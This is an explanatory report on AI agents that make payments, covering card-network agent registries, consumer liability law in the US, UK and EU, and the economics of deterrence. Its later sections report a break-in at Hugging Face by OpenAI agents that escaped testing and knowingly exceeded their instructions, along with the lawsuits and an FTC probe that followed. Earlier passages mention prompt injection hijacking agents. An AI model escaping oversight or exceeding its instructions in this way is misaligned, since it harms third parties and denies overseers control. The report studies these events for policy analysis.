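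Agents already make real payments through these schemes, mostly in small trials. On October 20 Visa and two companies that handle business invoices, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which an agent pays suppliers. A company that uses BILL approves an invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent, which is listed in Visa's directory, then goes to the supplier's payment website with a token in place of a card number. Billtrust, which runs the website, recognises the agent through the Trusted Agent Protocol and lets it pay.

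The agent does not choose which invoices to pay, according to Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026). The signature replaces an ordinary login and can also replace a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out, so an employee no longer has to enter the payment details by hand. The three companies say the system handles real transactions, but they have not disclosed how many, how much money was involved or when other firms can use it.

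The South Korean card company Hyundai Card and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, tested an agent that had more to decide. The agent had to keep enough euros in a company account in Frankfurt and could request currency trades to do so. Kinexys checked the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own AI agent could then carry out the trade, send the request to a human or refuse it. Sending people only the doubtful requests could help with the problem of excessive approval requests.

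However, the test used mock transactions between fictitious overseas subsidiaries (홍, 2026, *AI 혁신 '룰 메이커' 정태영⋯현대카드, 차세대 금융거래 기술 잇단 검증*). Hyundai Card designed the scenario and the limits on the agents' authority, and Kinexys built the agents and the security checks. One agent dealt with one other in the test, and Kinexys plans to try one agent with many.

Other companies have announced single purchases as milestones. In March, an agent booked a ride in what Mastercard (2026) called South Korea's first live, authenticated agent transaction. In July, Visa and the Chinese payments company Lianlian (2026) reported that an agent had found and bought a product sample for a small business. The Spanish bank BBVA has completed an agent payment under a Visa programme that lets European banks test such payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and BBVA Show AI Agents Can Pay on Card Rails*. That payment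 used a biometric check to meet EU customer authentication rules. These announcements show that the technology has worked at least once, under conditions the companies chose.

Figures on adoption are scarce. American Express says it has completed "thousands" of agent payments, all in tests with AI companies, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Mastercard planned to offer Agent Pay to all its US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, but the number of eligible cardholders is a poor measure of how many use it. Brodsky expects agents to need a person's prior approval for payments until banks and shops build know-your-agent checks into their fraud systems.

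The schemes also have to work together. Visa and Mastercard began with separate directories, so a developer might have to register the same agent twice. On September 9, the two networks and Ant International, a Singapore-based payments company, announced plans to develop a shared framework, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes the aim as simplifying agent payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping safeguards in place. Hong Kong is also testing know-your-agent controls, according to PYMNTS's *Hong Kong Tests ‘Know Your Agent’ Controls in Payment Workflows* (2026).

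### What the schemes record about an agent

Chan and colleagues' proposals for agent IDs covered test results, past incidents and links to other agents, as well as identity and permission. The table compares those proposals with Visa's developer guides, Cloudflare's account of both card networks' checks and AP2's main specification.

| Information | Visa | Mastercard | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting | Registered public key | Registered public key | Public key in the mandates |
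| Which instance of the agent | Unclear, since copies might share a key | Unclear, for the same reason | Possibly, if each instance has its own key |
| Who the user is | Optional, with consent | Through the card behind the token | Through the user's or provider's signature |
| What the agent may do | Browse or pay | Pay within the token's limits | Make purchases that meet the user's conditions |
| Links to other agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Outside the current version |
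| Model used | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Past incidents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The schemes may have room for more information about agents. Visa's sample directory stores unspecified "metadata" about each agent, and the first version of AP2 included a container for risk signals that merchants, payment processors and banks might need. The networks may ask developers about testing when they register an agent, but a merchant that follows the published checks would not learn the test results.

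A valid signature does not identify the model an agent runs or show how the agent has behaved elsewhere. If researchers discovered a prompt injection that worked on a particular model, an airline could not tell from the signatures which visiting agents ran that model. An agent that had just caused trouble at one shop would still have a valid signature at the next, unless the network had already removed it from the directory.

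*SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, warns that a system can confirm that a key is genuine without knowing which person or company is responsible for an action taken with it. Card networks have an advantage over blockchains here, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity. But that check only identifies the payer, and the company that built or ran the agent may be at fault.

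Some writers on finance want know-your-agent checks to cover more. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes five checks, including one on what the agent can do and which model and tools it uses, and another on who can pause it, withdraw its authority or correct its mistakes. It also recommends that firms keep monitoring agents after registration, because an agent may switch to another company's model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead proposes keeping identity credentials unchanged and adding a separate profile with evidence of how reliably the agent performs.

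A separate profile seems more practical for shopping. An airline has to check a signature almost instantly, whereas test results take time to interpret and go out of date when a developer updates the model. But nobody has to ask for the profile, and if airlines sell just as many tickets without it, developers will have little reason to pay for the tests.

The networks could compile a record of incidents themselves. They can see which payments customers dispute and, through these schemes, which payments came from agents. They could therefore calculate how often each registered agent's purchases are disputed, and warn merchants about the worst agents. This record would still miss small overpayments that nobody disputes. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have both released products for managing the risks of agents.

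### Who writes the rules, and for whom?

Payment companies earn money when people buy things, so they want people to trust agents to make purchases. An American Express executive told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in agents would eventually bring the company more transactions. The company gives payment credentials only to verified agents and expects this to reduce disputes.

The networks also want to keep their place in the market. As AI companies take over the checkout, Visa is "racing to stay embedded" in transactions, according to Axios' *Visa unveils AI agent payment platform* (2026). Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, sees a similar motive in Google's decision to hand AP2 to an industry body that writes standards for secure login. The donation makes AP2 less dependent on one company, but it also helps keep Google involved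 in agent payments. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is passing to whoever decides what the software may do.

Customers and merchants share some of these interests. A traveller benefits from a token that thieves cannot reuse, and an airline benefits from admitting real customers' agents. Their interests diverge when an agent steers its user towards a product that earns the deployer a commission. The purchase could pass every check in all three schemes, and the network would still collect its fee. Mastercard is rolling out "Insight Tokens" to help agents personalise shopping, which could serve customers well or make them easier to persuade.

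The people who write the standards come mainly from the industry. At the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group turning AP2 and a related Mastercard framework into common specifications. Members from Google, OpenAI and the American pharmacy chain CVS Health chair a parallel group on how agents prove their identity. These companies know the technology and can put a standard into use quickly, but none has the job of representing consumers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also warns against letting such a system become a "walled garden", a concern related to the networks' power to decide which agents may take part.

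Card networks' earlier rules on fraud suggest that private rules can work quickly. From October 2015, the main American networks generally put the loss from counterfeit-card fraud in shops on whichever party, the shop or the customer's bank, had not adopted chip cards. No law required the chips, but shops across the country replaced their card terminals, and counterfeit fraud in shops fell. The networks made exceptions where the change was expensive, giving petrol stations until 2021 to upgrade their pumps. Meanwhile, criminals turned increasingly to online purchases, where a chip offers no protection.

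The networks' security standard for companies that handle card data has a more mixed record. The retailer Target passed an assessment under this standard in September 2013, but about two months later criminals broke into its payment systems and stole some 40 million card numbers. Registration as an approved agent could give merchants similar false reassurance, particularly if the networks check an agent once and its developer then changes the model.

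Networks could probably get most shopping agents to register and sign their requests without a new law, because agents need a way to pay and merchants want to avoid fraud. But some of the harm would move to activity the networks' rules do not cover. In ScamWorld, an agent sent a $150 deposit through Zelle, a bank transfer that a card network's checks would not have covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face bought nothing, so they would not have faced those checks either. A card network has a commercial reason to demand safety tests that predict disputed payments, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether an agent would resist being shut down.

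## Who is liable when an agent harms a consumer?

An agent can pass every check that the payment networks run and still buy the wrong ticket. Who bears the loss depends largely on whose agent made the mistake. If an airline's agent misleads a customer, the airline is usually responsible. If the customer's own agent overspends, the customer may struggle to recover the money, because the bank followed a valid instruction and the airline supplied the ticket it sold.

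The agent itself cannot owe damages or own property to pay them with, because AI has no legal personhood in the United States (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026).

### When a business's agent misleads a customer

An early case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

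In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied that it was liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

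The decision against Air Canada does not bind other courts. It also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent could also have refused the refund. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might therefore argue that it had taken reasonable care.

That argument is weaker under British consumer law. Under the CMA's guidance of March 2026, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. If an agent handles refunds, the CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to review its conversations regularly and the business to fix errors quickly. The guidance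 explains existing law, so it gives customers no new rights.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to. A refund policy that an agent invents could meet that test. The Commission enforces the ban against most companies, and the Department of Transportation enforces a similar one against airlines. Customers cannot sue under the Act, but they can sue under many state consumer laws.

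California has also ruled out the kind of defence Air Canada tried. Since January 2026, a state law, AB 316, has barred defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from blaming it for harm, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). Defendants can still argue, for example, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### A $900 ticket from the customer's own agent

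Suppose the traveller gives an agent a payment card and a limit of $400, and the agent buys a $900 ticket. The traveller never agreed to pay $900, but the payment may still count as authorised, because "unauthorised" has a narrower meaning in US payment law than in everyday use. For unauthorised payments, the customer typically loses no more than $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Those caps do not apply to authorised payments.

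Regulation E covers debit cards and bank transfers. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it (CFPB, *§ 1005.2 Definitions*). The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or login to. If a man lends his sister a debit card to buy groceries and she buys a television, he is fully liable unless he had already told the bank that she could no longer use the card.

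The bank seems to win whether or not a court finds that another person initiated the payment. "Person" here means a human being or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. The exception for borrowed cards therefore cannot apply to the agent, but a payment that no other person initiated does not meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer either, and a court could treat the agent as a tool the traveller used to pay. If the court instead treats the deployer as the person who initiated the payment, the traveller probably gave the deployer access, so the exception applies. The traveller also received a ticket, which may count as a benefit.

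The rule for credit cards, Regulation Z, uses a broader idea of authority. Under CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a payment is unauthorised only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority exists when a cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may use the card. State or other applicable law determines whether it exists.

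In a case available on FindLaw, an employee charged purchases to her company's American Express card without permission, and the company kept paying the bills. An American appeals court held that by paying, the company had given her apparent authority for later charges. A traveller who pays for several months of an AI agent's purchases before complaining might face a similar argument.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this carries over to AI agents. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin thinks the law on disputes between users and their banks is mostly clear, and that someone who gives an agent their card details or login generally has to pay for what it buys. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) finds that Regulation E has no clear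 framework for cases where an agent violates its user's instructions.

Goodwin's view seems right for a simple overspend but less convincing when a criminal has hijacked the agent. Both regulations treat a payment as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card through fraud or robbery. A criminal who controls an agent through hidden instructions on a web page uses the traveller's card without obtaining it, and the regulations do not mention that situation.

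The bank's position may also weaken if it knew about the limit. A bank that sees only a valid credit card can reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to spend $900, but this is harder to argue if the payment token carried a $400 limit that the bank could see. The payment networks' new controls could therefore prevent some mistakes and give customers a better legal argument, though that argument is untested.

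Banks are acting before the courts settle who is liable. In November 2026 Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their AI agents behave with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). A bank cannot use an agreement to impose more liability for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows (Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). Such terms will therefore matter most where the payment was authorised anyway. Major American banks have also begun to detect and remove outside agents that act in customers' accounts without the bank's permission (PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026)).

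If the traveller paid by credit card, Regulation Z also lets them dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some people who merely dislike their agent's choice to report it as a failed delivery. When such a claim succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many disputes risks penalties or losing its payment processor. An airline that delivered the ticket it advertised should have a good defence, but it still has to spend time on the dispute.

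Firms that use agents have less protection than consumers. For wire transfers and other commercial payment orders, a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally has to honour the payment even if nobody there authorised it.

### How British and European rules differ

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. A record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. A bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The traveller could argue that their consent covered only fares below $400. The bank could reply that the traveller had let the agent consent on their behalf.

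Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June discussion of this problem. One view was that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent. Participants considered an agent with a £200 limit that finds the right product for £202. Many customers would gladly pay the extra £2, but if the agent may exceed its limit by £2, somebody has to decide how far over it may go. This question hardly arises at $900, more than twice the traveller's limit.

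European and British law also lets customers reclaim some card payments that they did authorise. The customer must have agreed to pay without knowing the exact amount, the charge must be higher than they could reasonably have expected, and they must ask for a refund within eight weeks. These rules suit cases such as a hotel adding an unexpectedly large bill to a guest's card. The traveller, who expected to pay under $400, could also try to use them. However, the agent saw the exact price before it paid, and the claim fails if the law treats the agent's knowledge as the traveller's.

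Payments to criminals raise a similar difficulty. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules assume that the criminal deceived the consumer. In the ScamWorld experiment, fake websites deceived an agent, whose user might never have seen them.

New rules may resolve some of this. According to Clifford Chance, the UK Treasury has signalled that its planned reform of payments regulation will cover payments by agents, and the Financial Conduct Authority is expected to issue guidance.

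### Proof without compensation

Better records would settle many arguments about what happened, but they would not oblige anyone to pay. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

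A signed mandate under Google's payment protocol links a payment to what the user authorised. If a traveller signed a mandate with a $400 limit and a $900 payment went through anyway, the records could show who failed to check the limit. But if the agent had drafted the mandate with a $1,000 limit and the traveller had approved it without reading the figure, the signature would be good evidence that the traveller had authorised the purchase. In either case, the traveller would get the money back only if a law or contract required someone to return it.

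Participants in the June roundtable thought that a well-defined mandate resolved many questions about liability, but doubted that consumers would always understand what they were signing. A mandate with a precise price limit can also leave other terms unspecified. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, but leaves the passenger only one hour to clear customs and recheck their bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. An agent could reduce such disputes by showing the user every important term before it pays, but this would make the product less convenient.

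Card networks have started to regulate the companies that offer these agents. According to Goodwin, Visa requires them to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

Some companies may choose to cover the loss. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. At a banking conference that month, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). One advantage is that the provider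 can improve the agent. This approach would work less well if the instructions were ambiguous, because the provider would then have to pay for errors caused by the customer's unclear wording.

### From the deployer to the developer

If the bank and the airline owe nothing, the traveller has to seek compensation from the companies behind the agent. The table shows the main claims for the $900 ticket. It lists each role as a separate company, although one company may be both the deployer and the developer.

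| Party | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The payment was unauthorised | The traveller gave the agent access |
| Airline | It misled the agent about the price or the ticket | It may have described both correctly |
| Deployer | It broke its contract or made false claims about the agent | Its terms may limit damages |
| Developer of the model | It was negligent | It has no contract with the traveller, whose loss is purely financial |
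| Provider of a tool, such as a fare search | It supplied wrong information | It has no contract with the traveller, and the fault may be hard to trace |

The deployer is usually the best party to sue, because the traveller has a contract with it. American terms of service often require customers to use private arbitration and bar them from suing as a group, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $500. In the UK, a company that provides a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms cannot exclude that duty. The traveller would still have to show that a careful deployer would have prevented the purchase. An activity log showing that the agent had received the limit and that no software enforced it would be strong evidence.

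The parties may also dispute the size of the loss. If a suitable ticket was available for $380, the agent's mistake cost the traveller $520. If every Friday flight cost at least $900, a careful agent would have bought nothing. A traveller who then used the ticket would have got something for the money, and might have legally accepted the purchase by flying.

Agency law would give the traveller a stronger claim if the deployer counted as the traveller's legal agent. A human travel agent must be loyal to the client and can owe compensation for exceeding the client's instructions. A company that sells a booking tool normally has no duty of loyalty. American agency law treats software as its user's instrument, which suggests that the deployer is only selling a tool. But a company that advertises an assistant that will shop on the customer's behalf sounds much more like a travel agent.

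One American case shows how a vendor could be held liable under agency law. A court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that its AI tool had acted as an agent for the employers using it. The case concerns hiring rather than consumer harm, and the claimants have not won yet, but under this theory a software company may be directly liable to people who never signed its contract. PYMNTS also reports a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit that contracts between vendors and the businesses using their agents do not bind consumers or regulators. Such contracts determine which company finally pays, but they do not limit whom the customer can sue.

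Negligence claims against the developer face a different problem, because American and English courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, such as the cost of an overpriced ticket, to someone who had no contract or other close relationship with the defendant. Someone whom an agent physically injured would have a much better case. If a fare-search tool gave the agent the wrong price, the traveller might do better to claim against the deployer and let it pursue the tool's provider under their contract.

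### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable whether or not it was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, so a consumer could bring a claim against the developer of an agent's model. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

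The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

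The directive would not help with the $900 ticket, because it does not cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, so a person whose agent erased irreplaceable family photographs might have a claim. PocketOS could not claim under the directive if something similar happened in Europe, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

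The directive therefore does more for victims of physical accidents than for victims of many of the harms that FATE researchers study. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company's fault caused damage, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Victims of discrimination or financial loss have to rely on other laws.

### Questions that courts and regulators have not settled

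According to Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants handle payment disputes, as of November 2026 no law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK was written specifically for purchases by agents, and American regulators had not applied the test of authority to such purchases. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation as banks move to keep agents out of customers' accounts.

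Courts are already considering whether an agent may use a website with only its user's permission. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. By June the case was before an appeals court. It does not decide who pays for a bad purchase, but if the ruling stands, a shop could exclude agents it considers unsafe as well as agents that find customers better prices elsewhere.

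Several other questions remain open:

- **Loyalty.** If an agent picks a worse flight because the airline pays its deployer a commission, has the deployer broken a duty to the traveller? One participant in the June roundtable proposed requiring agents to act in consumers' best interests.
- **Chains of agents.** If the traveller's agent hires a booking agent from another company, and each makes a small mistake, how should the companies divide the loss?
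- **Updates.** When does a new version of a model count as a new product under the Product Liability Directive? The directive treats a substantial modification as a new product, but developers change their models often, and it may be hard to say which changes are substantial.

A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for their users. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority to an agent. But as Fortune notes, the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the shop's and the payment service's data, so the shirt buyer might still lack the crucial evidence.

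On November 11 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which includes rules on manipulative web design, personalised prices and AI agents that act for consumers. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so probably not before 2028.

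## Does liability give companies a reason to make agents safer?

A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. Economists call this deterrence. Its strength depends on how much of the loss the company pays. That share falls when customers don't complain, when nobody can prove what went wrong, or when the loss exceeds the company's assets.

### A five-cent check

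Take an invented shopping agent that makes a $60 mistake in 0.20% of purchases. Its deployer could add a check, such as a second model that compares each order with the customer's instructions. The check costs $0.05 per purchase and cuts the error rate to 0.05%. The average saving per purchase is

(0.0020 − 0.0005) × $60 = $0.09.

The check costs five cents and prevents nine cents of harm, so it is worth having. But the deployer saves only the share of the nine cents that it would have had to pay. It will add the check only if it bears more than 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%, of the loss.

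The deployer could easily bear less of the loss. Suppose 70% of customers notice the mistake, 70% of those complain, and the deployer refunds 80% of the complaints. It then pays for 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 39% of the losses. The check would save it about 3.5 cents per purchase, which is less than the check costs, so the deployer leaves it out. Good records would raise the deployer's share, because customers with proof get refunds more often, and so would higher damages. If the deployer had to pay $153 for each $60 mistake that now leads to a refund, it would bear the full cost of its mistakes on average.

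These figures assume strict liability, under which the deployer is liable however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court might well find it careless to omit a five-cent check that prevents nine cents of harm. The deployer would then owe nothing if it added the check, but if it did not, it would be liable for all its errors, which cause 12 cents of losses per purchase. It would add the check if it expected to pay more than 42% of those losses. However, the customer's lawyer would have to find out that the check was available.

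### Losses larger than the company

Now take an invented developer worth $10 billion, whose agents have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safety measure costs $2 million a year and halves that chance. Its yearly value to society is

0.00005 × $100 billion = $5 million.

The developer cannot pay more than the $10 billion it owns, so the measure is worth only 0.00005 × $10 billion = $0.5 million to it. It has no financial reason to spend the $2 million. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem", in which a court can order a company to pay more than it owns but nobody can collect the excess.

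With these figures, the measure would pay for itself at a company worth $40 billion. The largest AI developers are worth much more, so the limit matters most for smaller companies and for even larger disasters. In the worst cases that safety researchers consider, no court would be left to award damages. The calculation also assumes that the 1-in-10,000 chance is known, but a real company would have to estimate it and might prefer a low estimate.

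Liability therefore works best as a deterrent when losses are frequent, traceable and small enough for the company to pay. An unwanted purchase often meets these conditions, while a catastrophe may meet none. But many present harms are also a poor fit. For example, a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring agent usually doesn't know why, and so has little reason to sue.

### Did liability make other industries safer?

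Workplace injuries come close to the ideal case for liability. American employers generally have to compensate injured workers whoever was at fault, and a large employer's insurance premium rises with its accident record. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be more than a fifth higher without this system.

Evidence from driving is less clear. Some American states adopted "no-fault" insurance, which limits drivers' liability for the accidents they cause. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that these laws increased traffic deaths, but Paul Heaton and Eric Helland later found no such effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, so liability may add little.

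In medicine, liability seems to have changed behaviour without making patients safer. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in the American military health system who could sue over their treatment with those who could not. Hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Deployers of agents could respond to lawsuits similarly by adding warnings and approval requests that look good in court but which users soon click through without reading.

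### California's suit against OpenAI

The July break-in at Hugging Face has become a test of whether companies can be held liable for a loss of oversight. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It also invokes a law that lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is roughly a condition that endangers or obstructs a considerable number of people at once.

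California mainly argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. According to the state, OpenAI knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, and missed signs that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

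OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The first argument is a weak defence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

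Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, adds that the state seeks damages, but the complaint's title does not list them. Whether the state seeks damages matters to the victim, Hugging Face. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out, a company hacked by another firm's agents pays for its own cleanup, and civil penalties would not go to Hugging Face.

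The penalties could be small or very large, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. PYMNTS puts the number of actions in the attack at 17,600. If each counted as a violation, the maximum would be $44 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. If a court instead counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of surgical mesh, the courts counted individual marketing communications, and the company had to pay California about $302 million.

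The two laws do not apply equally well to the break-in. The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. If those statements were misleading, the law applies fairly easily, but it punishes the misleading statements rather than the danger itself. A developer that tested agents just as carelessly but said nothing about safety would escape this claim, so the safest legal response might be for companies to promise less.

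The nuisance claim would let a judge order a company to end a danger before it causes a disaster, which avoids the problem of collecting $100 billion afterwards. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. California's courts used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. Those cases concerned products that customers had bought, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself. That makes the break-in more like a factory leak, a traditional subject of nuisance law. The state still has to show that the danger continues, and it cites similar attacks that OpenAI and others have identified since July.

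In June the Florida Attorney General's Office brought deception and nuisance claims against OpenAI over harm it says ChatGPT has done to the public. The same two legal theories now cover both harm from a consumer chatbot and a loss of oversight in a laboratory, which gives some practical support to a joint research agenda on present harms and catastrophic risk. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which could influence decisions at a company too rich for fines to deter.

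### The Federal Trade Commission and "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents. On October 14, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

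FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the word "rogue" for AI agents. At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson called agents tools without wills of their own, and said audit trails showed that agents their makers described as breaking loose had followed instructions. Ferguson concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*).

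This claim is a poor description of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents knowingly went beyond their instructions, but Ferguson's conclusion does not depend on it. California reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and should have guarded against that. California's argument is better because it also covers agents that disobey.

Ferguson's earlier views show how hard it can be to prove a practice unfair under the law. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson dissented because the law requires proof of substantial injury that consumers cannot avoid, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, adds that Ferguson would hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible only if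 it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool illegally. The FTC withdrew the Rytr order in December 2025, under Ferguson's leadership.

The FTC would have an easier case against OpenAI than against Rytr in one respect, because OpenAI ran the agents itself. But the immediate victim was another technology company, and the FTC would have to show that consumers suffered or were likely to suffer a substantial injury. The main federal hacking law requires someone to have gained access intentionally, according to Zweifel-Keegan's account of testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

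The FTC's remedies are also weak at first. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and then seek large fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order. Orders must be specific enough to enforce. In 2018 an appeals court threw out one that told LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because it was too vague. An order to "monitor agents adequately" might fail for the same reason. Technical standards for monitoring and logs would make it easier to write enforceable orders.

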